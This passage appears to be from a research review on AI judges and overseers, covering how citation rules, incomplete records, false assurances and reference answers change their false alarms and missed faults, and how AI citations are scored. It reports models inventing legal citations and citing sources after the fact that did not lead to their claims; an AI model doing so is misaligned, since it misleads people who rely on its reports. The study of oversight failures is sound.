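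Much of this gain comes from fewer baseless objections, which is what people hope a citation rule will achieve. On a set of news summaries, a judge without the article flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences, and its recall fell by about eight percentage points. Giving an overseer the source may therefore remove many of these objections before any rule applies. The gain was much smaller for dialogues, and the source reduced recall by 7 to 11 points when the judge reviewed translations from English into German and Russian.

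Extra evidence helps less when the overseer can already read what it needs. In Liu and Gao (2026), *Trusting the Tool*, models looked for security flaws in C and C++ functions, with or without notes from an analysis program about the safety checks in the code. Accurate notes raised accuracy by only 0.02, within the margin of error. In an early trial on 30 pairs of flawed and repaired functions, models that read the code alone judged 10 pairs correctly. When the notes came as a checklist, they judged only five or six pairs correctly, because they declared more functions safe once they had finished the list. An overseer under a citation rule could make the same mistake if it treats the available evidence as a list of everything that could be wrong.

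Kumar and colleagues also tested whether any plausible source would help by giving the judge passages of the same length from another item in the same kind of task. False alarms rose from 12.4 per error-free answer with no passages to 20.9 with the wrong ones. Recall also rose, from 61% to 76%, apparently because the judge flagged so much more text that it hit more real errors by chance. The right passages reduced false alarms to 7.5. In the second-floor case, a judge given passages about bathroom renovation could quote real prices from them and still raise a baseless objection. Anyone checking citations must therefore confirm that the quotation is accurate and that it comes from the right source.

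A correct answer can also be the wrong evidence. Many evaluation systems already hold a reference answer for each question, and it seems natural to show it to the judge. On the news summaries, the reference was another summary of the same article, written by a person. These were the results:

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
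| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Two good summaries of the same article can include different facts. The judge seems to have treated facts missing from the reference as errors, even when it could find them in the article. A citation rule for open-ended work should therefore not count a mismatch with one good example as evidence of a fault. The reference did help on questions with a single correct answer, where balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference and 0.852 with the source material.

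Even showing a judge the question can prompt baseless objections. A judge that saw short answers without their source flagged 20% of the correct ones, and 54% when it also saw the questions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer and object to any other, although the prompts also differed in wording. A citation rule would exclude such objections, because the judge's belief is not part of the record.

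### Forms of evidence

The citation test was one of several ways in which Kumar and colleagues presented the same source to the same judge:

| Form of the source | Recall | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| Numbered sentences, citation required | 92.2% | 2.88 |
| Only the three sentences nearest each claim | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Full text without those sentences | 87.0% | Nearly three times the full-text rate |
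| Evidence graph written out as text | 97.9% | 18.39 |

The three nearest sentences made up 11% of the source but preserved almost all of the judge's recall. This suggests that the evidence for most faults in this material is short enough to cite, which is encouraging for citation rules. False alarms rose slightly, which is a reason to let checkers see the surrounding text as well.

The evidence graph came from another reviewer the researchers built, which could not object without naming its evidence. It used a small model that only estimates whether one statement follows from another. A program ran this model on the claims in an answer and the sentences in the source, and connected them with links such as "supports" and "conflicts with". It then reported a fault wherever the links formed a suspicious pattern, and listed the sentences and probabilities behind it.

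On 390 answers, this reviewer found about as many errors as the language model did (92.7% compared with 91.5%) and raised fewer false alarms (5.6 per error-free answer compared with 7.5). But it failed on summaries, flagging 96% of the faulty ones and 92% of the sound ones. Good summaries paraphrase their source, and the reviewer's small model mistook paraphrases for unsupported claims, even though the reviewer cited evidence for these objections too. When the language model received the graph as text, it found almost every error but raised more than five times as many false alarms as with the full text. The graph already marked possible conflicts, which may have led the model to object without checking each one.

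Telling the judge what counts as a fault did more to reduce false alarms than asking for citations. On the same 166 answers, stating the requirements removed 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 0.48 for the citation test. The first figure is an average across different combinations of inputs, so the two are only roughly comparable. The benefit depends on how the requirements are written. In a different task, a list of 25 fault types raised recall by 7.7 percentage points but false alarms by 19.

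### When a system acts on the objections

A person who reads a baseless objection can ignore it, but a system that revises its work automatically may damage something that was correct. Kumar and colleagues studied this with a repair loop, in which a model writes a response, receives a report of its faults and revises the response. A program or an answer key then scores most of the revisions, so the judge doesn't grade the results of its own advice. The table shows the share of requirements met or answers correct after one round:

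| Source of the report | Following instructions | Answering questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the relevant material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the relevant material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No report, only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Perfect defect list | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The instruction-following task had 1,664 requirements that a program could check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. The judge without the relevant material saw only the response, so it might complain that a response was too short when the user had asked for a short one. The writer would then lengthen it and break the limit.

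Writers who acted on this judge's reports fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. Writers with no report fixed 98 and broke 56, so the reports led to about six times as many broken requirements and no more fixes. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken requirements. The writers broke the other 146 while making changes aimed at something else. Counting false alarms therefore understates the harm, because a single baseless objection can also lead writers to break requirements that the judge hadn't flagged.

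The responses already met 84% of the requirements, so acting on the reports could break about five times as many requirements as it could fix. Further rounds lowered the share of requirements met. On a subset of 300 responses, it fell from 85% to 73%, then to 71% and 68%.

Hiding all instructions from the judge is an extreme case, so the researchers also hid only the formatting requirements, as might happen if they were in a system prompt the judge never receives. Revisions then fixed 28 requirements and broke 66. On the question-answering task, the judge saw the question but not the source, and revising from its reports lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. But a bare instruction to revise lowered it by three, so most of that harm may have come from revising itself. In arithmetic, the bare instruction did the most damage, breaking 69 of 265 correct solutions.

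The perfect defect list came from the checking program or answer key, so it never included a fault that wasn't there. On the instruction task, it led to changes in only 236 of 1,080 responses, and those changes broke 13 requirements, all as side effects. This shows how much an overseer could achieve by eliminating baseless objections, but the final score was only three percentage points higher than with a bare instruction to revise.

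Kumar and colleagues conclude that the precision of the reports matters most in a repair loop. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. They noticed the pattern only after their predicted ranking had failed on the instruction task, and then correctly predicted it for the other two tasks. But each of those two rankings had only three items (the judge without the material, the judge with it and the perfect list), so a random guess would be right one time in six. The perfect list also contains no objections to correct answers, so the system never revises those answers and cannot make them wrong. Its advantage is therefore partly guaranteed by the design, and the predictions test little more than whether the judge with the material beats the judge without it.

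Precision alone doesn't explain some of the other results. Telling the judge to check whether the response met every requirement, rather than whether it was good, cut the share of satisfied requirements it wrongly flagged from 55% to 41%, but the revised responses were no better. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the judge and could see the relevant material, its reports raised accuracy by 16 percentage points on questions and 6 on arithmetic, while the perfect list raised it by only 5 and 3. On those tasks the list only marked answers as wrong, whereas the judge also described the fault. So an objection's usefulness depends on the information it gives the writer as well as on whether it is correct, which is a point in favour of asking for evidence. But none of the repair loops required citations, so the effect of that requirement on revised work is still unknown.

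Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions in advance and tested 81. Only 32 met their numerical thresholds, and 50 came out in the predicted direction. All four predictions about the form of the source failed, including the one about citations. The predictions that held were mostly broad contrasts, such as the gap between judges with and without the source. The researchers logged the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm when they were made, but so many reported failures make selective reporting less of a worry.

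### Evidence that a machine can check

*ProofPatch* uses a standard of evidence that is about as strict as possible. It helps people review mathematical statements written in Lean, a formal language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks proofs. The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. *ProofPatch* therefore looks for signs of a mismatch by altering the statement and testing the result.

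For natural numbers with *m* ≤ *n*, *n* − *m* + *m* = *n*. If the tool removes the condition *m* ≤ *n*, it finds a counterexample at *n* = 0 and *m* = 1. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. The condition is therefore necessary. If a statement still holds without one of its conditions, someone may have added a condition that the original didn't have. A counterexample to the statement as written and conditions that contradict one another are stronger signs of a fault.

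Using the broad version of this evidence, which counts all three signs, identified 8.1% of the unfaithful statements in the set of 1,527, compared with 87.2% for the AI judge, Qwen3.5-122B. Its precision was only slightly higher, at 88% compared with about 87% for the judge. The judge's precision was 90.5% on the textbook exercises that made up most of the set, but much lower precision on graduate-level statements reduced its overall figure.

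The strict version, which leaves out unnecessary conditions, flagged 47 statements and made only two apparent errors, both debatable. Human labelers marked these two statements as faithful versions of a textbook exercise, but both are false when *n* = 0, a case the reference version excludes.

We can calculate from these figures how a strict citation rule would have affected the judge. The judge raised about 906 objections, of which about 792 were correct. The strict evidence backed 40 of the objections, all correct. Discarding the rest would have given perfect precision on this set, but recall would have fallen from 87% to about 4%. The rule would have removed about 114 false alarms and 752 true objections, so it would be worthwhile only if a false alarm were more than six times as bad as a miss.

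Adding the evidence to the judge's prompt didn't help either. Accuracy went from 84.5% to 84.0%. There was little room for improvement, because the judge had already flagged 40 of the 47 statements that the strict evidence identified. For most of the other unfaithful statements, the tool provided no evidence.

A milder rule could let the judge cite the original wording next to the formal version. This would cover many more faults, such as a formal statement with "for some number" where the original has "for every number". But a person or another model would have to decide whether the two versions differ in meaning, because the kernel can't.

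## Experiments with incomplete records

For most of the unfaithful mathematical statements, the checking tool returned no evidence. An overseer can misread an empty result as a sign that the work is sound or as proof that something is wrong. Experiments in 2026 measured both errors. None compared the same overseer with and without a citation rule, but they tested the kind of record that such a rule depends on.

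### A record with half its entries missing

Shah, Kakade and Patel, in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four judges to check whether a cited document was still current. They used Requests for Comments (RFCs), numbered documents that describe how the internet works, including its technical standards. A new RFC sometimes replaces an older one, and the publisher's index lists every replacement, which gave the researchers a reliable answer key. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote four test items. Each item asked which document specifies a topic on a given date and supplied an answer for the judge to review:

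| Item | What the answer cites | Is it correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | An old RFC, after a newer one replaced it | No |
| Control | The newer RFC, on the same date | Yes |
| Date control | The old RFC, on a date before the newer one existed | Yes |
| Decoy | A different old RFC, which a newer one amended but did not replace | Yes |

The correct answers show which judges take shortcuts. A judge that objects to every old document will catch the faults but also flag the date controls, and one that objects whenever it sees a newer document on the same subject will also flag the decoys. In a pilot, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults but also flagged 43 of 48 date controls.

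The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence that mentioned the replacement. In some conditions they also saw a line from an amendment record that gave the cited document's status. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from this record at random. For those 24 faults, the line wrongly listed the old document as "in force".

One of the 24 answers cited RFC 6312, a July 2011 guide to IPv6 in mobile networks. RFC 6342 replaced it a month later, with the same title and abstract. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught the outdated citation when it had only the two texts, but missed it when it also had the record.

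Judges had to choose a reason for each objection from a fixed list, such as "superseded" or "content error". A fault counted as caught only if the judge chose "superseded", because judges often object for other reasons. In the pilot, Gemini objected to all 24 faults when it saw only the citation, but gave the right reason for only 11. In the main experiment, three of the four judges each objected to between 19 and 22 of the 48 controls when they had both texts, but never gave "superseded" as the reason.

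With a complete record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, as a program that simply looked up each document would. These are their catches on the 24 faults that the incomplete record omitted, including three further ways of presenting the same record:

| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
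|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

When the record listed these documents as in force, every judge lost catches and none gained any. With so few faults, the results can depend heavily on which entries are missing. In the pilot, which deleted a different set, Claude kept 10 of its 11 catches. The researchers therefore deleted a second random half of the record. Gemini's catches fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5's from 24 to 10, Claude's from 19 to 12 and Gemma's from 17 to 0. The two sets shared 12 faults, so the finding is based on 36 distinct replacements.

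These results give a rough idea of how complete a record must be before it helps. Suppose a judge catches a share *t* of all faults from the texts alone, *r* of the faults that the record contains and *g* of those that it omits. Adding the record increases the total caught only if its coverage exceeds

(*t* − *g*) / (*r* − *g*)

That threshold is about 93% for GPT-5.5, 89% for Gemini, 67% for Gemma and 63% for Claude, assuming that *g* stays the same as the record improves. The hospitals in the 2025 inspection captured about half of harm events. But the record also prevented false alarms. GPT-5.5 flagged eight of the 48 decoys when it had only the texts, and none when it also had the incomplete record, which still described the decoys correctly.

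The judges could object on any ground, so this was not a test of a citation rule. Under a strict rule that accepted only the amendment record as evidence, no judge would have caught any of the 24 faults. If the rule also accepted the texts, a checker would have to decide whether a shared title and abstract prove that one document replaced another. These similarities only suggest a replacement, and every decoy that the judges flagged from the texts alone had nearly the same title as its newer neighbour.

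In this experiment, the judges raised no objection of any kind to most of the faults they missed. This was true of all 23 of Gemini's misses, all 15 of GPT-5.5's, all 24 of Gemma's and 13 of Claude's 15. The result challenges the filter example's assumption that the overseer raises an objection and the rule then discards it. A second queue for uncited objections can't help when the judge raises no objection.

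### Telling the judge about the gaps

Where replacements had been deleted, changing the wording from "in force", which was false, to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not restore the lost catches. Gemini's catches rose from one to six and the other judges' by at most two, but none of these changes was statistically significant. An incomplete record can therefore mislead a judge even when it contains no false statements.

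Labelling the record as an unverified note from an automated system, or warning that it omitted some replacements, worked much better. Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered most or all of their lost catches, though Claude had lost too few for its improvement to be statistically significant. Gemma recovered at most five of its 13 lost catches.

False alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 flagged ten decoys when the record carried the unverified label and eight with the warning, compared with none when the record appeared authoritative. Gemini flagged four with the label and six with the warning, also up from none. Shah and colleagues suggest that the judges went back to relying on the texts instead of weighing the two sources against each other, since the record was right about every decoy. But if a record is unreliable, there is some reason to doubt it about the decoys too, so the extra false alarms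 don't show that the judges weighed the evidence badly. A few may not be errors. All four judges flagged one decoy in which the newer RFC introduced a new version of a protocol, which a reader might reasonably prefer.

It is also unclear why the judges deferred to the record. They may have found a short status line easier to use than two abstracts. Or they may have trusted the record because nothing in the prompt suggested it was incomplete, which would be reasonable with an official-looking source.

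After seeing these results, the researchers added an option to the list of reasons. It let a judge report a conflict between the record and the texts, or report that it could not confirm whether the document was current. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. Judges used it only twice on correct answers. A second queue for doubts would therefore have recovered more than half of Gemini's missed faults with hardly any false alarms. It would have done little for the others, although Claude's ordinary catches rose from nine to 13 in this condition. The test was exploratory and used only one wording, so it justifies trying a second queue with a particular overseer but doesn't show that one will generally work.

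Models may also scrutinise reassuring evidence less than alarming evidence. Liu and Gao had models look for security flaws with the help of notes from an analysis program, and tested what happened when the notes were false. Some false notes claimed that the code contained a safety check that was missing. Compared with true notes about the same operations, these lowered detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. Other false notes claimed that a check was missing when it was there. These never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

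Instructions to be suspicious of assurances did not reliably help, and the best one failed on new code. A separate step checked each note against the code, then showed the model which notes were wrong. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. The gain for a second model was smaller and not statistically significant.

Because a citation rule applies only to objections, it would not stop a false assurance from leading an overseer to approve flawed code. An organisation worried about this error could also require evidence for approvals, at least when missing a flaw would have serious consequences.

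### Treating absence as proof of fabrication

The amendment record listed problems, so a missing entry made a bad citation look good. When a database lists genuine cases instead, a missing entry casts doubt on a valid citation. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) measured this effect using a benchmark of 1,300 legal excerpts, many with planted citation errors. AI agents checked the citations by searching the web and CourtListener, a free archive of US court opinions.

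CourtListener is incomplete. Of the 27,949 distinct citations that the researchers collected from appeal briefs, it could not find about 10%, mostly because they used reference numbers from the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis. The researchers left these citations unaltered. The test set contained 132 of them, and any agent that called one an error raised a false alarm:

| System | Share of the genuine but unlisted citations flagged |
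|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 10.9% |

Liu and colleagues say that weaker models treated absence from CourtListener as evidence of fabrication, while stronger ones looked elsewhere. The two best results fit this explanation, but the larger Qwen model flagged more of these citations than the smaller one. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 citations through other sources and left 33 undecided. When it couldn't find *Walters v. Benedict College* under its Westlaw number, it searched the web and found another court document that cited the case under the same number. A later Google Scholar search returned nothing, but GPT-5 reasoned that this was consistent with an unpublished order available only on Westlaw, and correctly accepted the citation.

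Claude Code searched for the opinion instead of its reference number. This search found cases that CourtListener held without their commercial numbers, but it did not check the numbers.

The archive holds about 90% of genuine citations. If 5% of all citations were invented, about two-thirds of the citations missing from the archive would still be genuine.

Gaps in the archive also caused agents to miss real errors. An agent needs a copy of the opinion with page numbers to check whether a citation gives the right page, but such copies often exist only in commercial databases. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. GPT-5 found all the invented cases but only 53% of the wrong page numbers, and Claude Code found fewer than 4% of the wrong page numbers.

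A citation rule might not remove the false accusations, because an overseer could cite a failed search. Anyone who checked by repeating the search on CourtListener would get the same result. If the rule accepts a failed search as evidence, it should therefore include the courts' test for missing entries, which is whether the database would normally contain the item.

*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) shows how a rule can handle claims that something is missing when the whole record is available. An AI checker examined reviewers' complaints that a paper lacked something. It could reject a complaint only by quoting at least eight consecutive words from the paper, and a program then searched the paper for the quote. It could uphold a complaint only after listing at least three terms it had searched for. It could also answer that it was unsure, or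 that the paper's text could not settle the matter. The listed terms let another person repeat or extend the search, though they don't prove it was thorough. The record was still imperfect because the checker read the final published version, which can make a valid complaint look baseless if the authors fixed the problem after the review.

An extra check can also stop a judge from deciding without evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), researchers withheld the relevant evidence for 300 claims and supplied material about other claims instead. A judge with 9 billion parameters still reached a verdict on 43 of them. When another model audited the proposed findings before any verdict, it accepted only about one in ten, compared with about half when the relevant evidence was present. Only the larger of the two auditors tested, with 27 billion parameters,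 clearly reduced the number of verdicts, to about 25. This audit is closer to an enforced citation rule than the other experiments are. However, a rule that blocked every verdict reached without the evidence would discard more right answers than wrong ones, because 63 to 81% of those verdicts were correct, depending on the set-up.

### Valid objections missing from the answer key

Incomplete records also distort measurements of how well overseers perform. Researchers usually count any objection that matches no known fault as a false alarm, so an overseer that finds a real but unlisted fault gets a lower score.

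*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) examines how large this effect can be. The system looks for limitations that the authors of a scientific paper have not acknowledged. Five AI critics, each with a specialty such as methodology or fairness, propose criticisms. Another model defends the paper, a moderator decides which criticisms survive, and a panel reviews those. The researchers compared the results with limitations taken from peer reviews and from later papers that cited the work. Only 40.3% of the system's criticisms matched a listed limitation. They then classified 100 of the unmatched criticisms by hand:

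| Type of unmatched criticism | Share |
|---|---|
| Real limitation, but more specific than the listed one | 40% |
| Plausible limitation that nobody had listed | 27% |
| Limitation that the paper already acknowledged | 20% |
| Wrong | 13% |

A criticism in the first group might identify one missing experiment when the list says only that the paper has too few experiments of that kind. If *m* is the share of objections that match the list and *u* is the share of unmatched ones that are valid, then

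true precision = *m* + (1 − *m*)*u*

Counting only the plausible unlisted limitations as valid raises precision from 40% to about 56%. Also counting the overly specific ones raises it to about 80%. These estimates are generous because the researchers graded their own system, which they acknowledge could bias them. The AI judge was also instructed to answer "no" whenever it was unsure of a match, which probably increased the number of unmatched criticisms.

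The list may be especially incomplete for some kinds of fault. Fairness accounted for 18.5% of the system's criticisms but only 0.9% of the listed limitations. The researchers think that human reviewers neglect fairness. That is plausible, but the system also had a critic whose only job was to find fairness problems, so it may have raised too many. We can't tell from the list which explanation is right.

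The researchers also examined 50 listed limitations that every system had missed. Finding 42% of them required knowledge from outside the paper. For instance, a 2025 paper reported that an audio synthesis method published in 2020 couldn't fully reproduce commercial sound effects. An overseer limited to the 2020 paper would have had no evidence of this to cite.

The researchers told the critics in *Tree-of-Concerns* to support each criticism with a quotation, but never tested the system without that instruction. Only 61.6% of the quotations appeared word for word in the paper. Two simpler systems quoted accurately 77 to 78% of the time, but their criticisms matched the list less often, with precision of 14.4% and 22.5%. The researchers attribute the looser quotations to critics combining evidence from several sections. If so, a program that required exact quotations would have discarded some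 of the best-supported criticisms. However, the researchers did not report how often inexact quotations accompanied valid criticisms.

Other benchmarks count objections in a similar way. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and counted every other finding as a false alarm, even if it correctly identified an error that was already there. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) called AI comments "false alarms" if they matched no human reviewer's concern, and counted between 4 and 54 of them per paper. These counts are useful for comparing overseers that find similar kinds of fault, but they can't show how many objections are baseless.

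This undercounting could make a citation rule look better than it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that an overseer raises 100 objections and a citation rule removes half of them:

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and in the answer key | 40 | 30 |
| Valid but not in the key | 20 | 5 |
| False | 40 | 15 |

When objections are scored against the key, the rule appears to remove 40 false alarms and only ten true objections, which would make it worthwhile unless a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. It actually removes 25 of each, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less bad than a false alarm. The error is largest when the key and the overseer's record have the same gaps. This is likely when people compiled both from the same logs or complaints, because both will omit any harm that nobody wrote down.

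The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because a citation rule may encourage an overseer to look for evidence where human reviewers don't, and an answer key based on human reviews would count what it finds there as false alarms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists directly judged AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. After an AI reviewer found a serious problem in one paper's code, a scientist wrote that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out".

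Researchers can reduce both biases by judging unmatched objections on their merits. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a code-review benchmark, has a separate category for comments that are factually correct and reasonable but match nothing a human reviewer said. It labels a comment "fabricated" only if the comment is factually wrong, for example because it reports a bug that doesn't exist. An experiment on a citation rule would need a similar category to tell whether the rule had removed baseless objections or reasonable ones that no human reviewer had raised.

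## How reliable AI citations are, and how far they sway AI judges

Judging an objection on its merits means checking its citation, which raises three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it led the model to the claim. A database lookup can often show whether the source exists, but someone has to read it to tell whether it supports the claim. Only an experiment on the model can show whether the source led to the claim, because a relevant passage looks the same whether the model relied on it or found it after making the claim.

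### Scoring citations

Researchers usually score citations with two measures:

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

citation recall = statements with a supporting citation ÷ all statements

These differ from the precision and recall of objections, which count faults. Suppose an overseer makes five statements about the second-floor reply (an invented example):

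| Statement | Passages cited | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The passages give a price of $100 to $300 per square foot | 1 | Yes |
| A second floor may need stronger foundations | 2 and 3 | Only passage 3 does |
| The owner will need a building permit | 2 | Yes |
| Building costs have risen recently | None | – |
| The assistant should have asked about floor area | None | – |

Three of the four citations support their statement, so citation precision is 75%. Three of the five statements have a supporting citation, so citation recall is 60%. Some versions of recall also count a statement whose cited passages support it only when read together.

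Both measures weight every statement equally. If the overseer had left out the citation for the price range, precision would fall only to 67% and recall to 40%, but the objection would have lost all its evidence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example. Asked how long a character called Gabby spends in a coma in *The Choice*, a model answered three months. It cited documents for the word "novel" and for the book's title, which was already in the question, but none for "three months". Such trivial citations can raise a model's average score. A citation rule should therefore score the statement that establishes the fault separately from the rest of the report.

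### Whether the source exists

Models still invent sources when they write from memory. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. With GPT-3.5, about 25% of the citations matched no real case or gave the wrong name for one. This fell to 1.2% with a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones, so checking the citations took more work.

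Fabricated citations are a greater risk when an overseer may cite outside documents, as a reviewer of scientific papers or legal briefs often must. If it may cite only the material it was given, anyone can see whether a cited passage exists.

Tools that look for invented references have their own false alarms. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested such tools on 2,526 references in the format that computer scientists use for their bibliographies. Of these, 1,036 were genuine. The researchers made most of the others by altering real references, for example by swapping the authors of two papers or changing a word in a title. These are some of the results on a set of 1,119 references, with a last column calculated from Bayes' rule:

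| Checker | Faulty references caught | Genuine references flagged | Share of flags that would be correct if 2% of references were faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the paper's digital identifier only | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |
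| Researchers' own program, then Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 99% | 4% | 35% |

In a paper with 50 references, one of them invented, Sonnet 4.6 would catch the invented one about nine times in ten but would also flag about eight genuine ones. Even a 2% rate of invented references may be too high, since Kim and colleagues found a rate indistinguishable from zero in real submissions. They also developed their own program alongside the benchmark, so they treat the program's results as an upper limit.

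Database searches helped GPT-5.1 catch more faults but not avoid false alarms, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it. Giving it the output of the researchers' program worked better, cutting the share of genuine references it flagged from 41% to 14%. But GPT-5.1 often overruled the program when the program was right, and it caught only 48% of swapped author lists, whereas the program alone caught 98.5%. Author lists are therefore better checked by a program that the model can't overrule.

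Some false alarms depended on the date of the reference or the wording of the prompt. When Kim and colleagues gave 11 models genuine biomedical references dated 2026, each model flagged between 95% and 100% of them. In 89% of these false alarms, the model's stated reason was that the date was in the future or beyond its training data. With biomedical references from 2021 to 2023, models gave that reason in 2% of false alarms. On a sample of 150 references, a terser prompt cut GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate from 58% to 21%, though the model also caught fewer faults.

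The best tool depends on what counts as a hallucinated reference. Four of the 14 error types describe a real work wrongly, for example by naming the wrong conference or leaving out some authors. Kim and colleagues scored 20 set-ups under three definitions, using a correlation between verdicts and the truth in which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

| Checker | Misdescribed works count as faults | Misdescribed works left out | Flagging a misdescribed work counts as a false alarm |
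|---|---|---|---|
| Program, then Sonnet 4.6 | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.668 |
| Program alone | 0.738 | 0.845 | 0.688 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.569 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.573 |

Under the last definition, 16 of the 20 set-ups changed rank, and the program on its own came first. The combined system did worse because it had caught nearly all the misdescribed works, and those catches now counted against it.

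Conferences define hallucinated references differently. In 2026, the machine learning conference ICML told its reviewers to count a reference as hallucinated only if they could find no document with a similar title. ICLR, another machine learning conference, also counted references with "egregiously incorrect" details. Kim and colleagues' categories are open to dispute because they group references with swapped author lists with references to works that don't exist, whereas ICML doesn't count swapped author lists as hallucinations.

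An organisation with a citation rule has to decide how to treat faulty citations. If a reader can still find the source, a wrong year is a poor reason to discard an objection, because the year is easy to correct. A reference that leads to no source should get no credit until the overseer produces the document.

Checking legal citations involves a similar trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. On Liu and colleagues' benchmark of excerpts from legal briefs, GPT-5 found 84% of the planted errors, but only 41% of its flags were correct. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found 63%, and 76% of its flags were correct. Half of the excerpts contained planted errors, so precision would probably be much lower in ordinary briefs. Without its search tools, GPT-5 found only 58% of the errors. GPT-5 also reached its limit of 30 steps per excerpt in 29.5% of tests, sometimes after repeating a failed search,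 so a checker can miss a bad citation because it runs out of steps.

### Whether the source supports the claim

The legal benchmark also included real cases cited for claims they don't support. GPT-5 found 83% of these misrepresentations, while weaker models found around half. GPT-5's result is encouraging but may overstate its ability. Some of the test material consisted of 300 statements by language models about what a court had decided, and 258 of them were wrong. A checker that rejected every statement would catch all 258, so we also need to know how many accurate statements a checker rejects.

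Liu and colleagues replaced a word or two in quotations with synonyms, and GPT-5 found 95% of the altered quotations. A lawyer needs to fix such a quotation, but its meaning is intact, so the case still supports the claim. An overseer's inexact quotation may likewise still support its objection, so someone should compare the quotation with the original before discarding the objection.

A more serious error is to claim more than the passage supports. Passage 1 says that costs may reach $400 or $500 per square foot. If an overseer cites it for the claim that a second floor costs $500 per square foot, the subject and the number match, but the claim is too strong because it presents a possible high figure as the actual cost. A program that searches for words can't detect this, and a checker that looks mainly for a matching topic will miss it too.

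A single accuracy score can hide which way a support checker errs. Suppose 60 of 100 citations support their claims and 40 don't, and two checkers review them (all figures invented):

| | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations accepted | 60 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Unsupporting citations accepted | 15 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| F1 for accepted citations | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The two checkers have identical F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, but the lenient checker accepts 15 objections with bad citations, while the strict one rejects 12 with good citations. The strict checker may suit a system that revises its work automatically, and the lenient one may be better for deciding which possible leaks of medical files a person should investigate.

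Whether a checker is too lenient or too strict also matters if developers use it to train an overseer. An overseer rewarded by a lenient checker can learn to cite loosely related passages, while one rewarded by a strict checker can learn to avoid raising faults that take several passages to establish. An organisation should therefore measure both error rates before using a checker, testing it on citations that people have read, including some that are on the right subject but don't support the claim.

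### Whether the source led to the claim

Even a citation that supports its claim can misrepresent how the model reached that claim. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The output would be the same whether the model took the answer from the document or produced it from what it learned in training and then searched for a document that supported it. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalization.

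A model that matches words instead of reading for meaning might cite a document that only praises Berlin's nightlife in support of an unrelated claim about Berlin. Wallat and colleagues used this weakness to test for after-the-fact citation. They had Command R+, a model designed to work from retrieved documents, answer questions with citations. They then copied a few of the words it had cited into a different document and asked again. When the model repeated the same statement, it cited the altered document in 57% of cases if that document was relevant but previously uncited, 55% if the model had earlier cited it for something else, and 12% if it was a random document.

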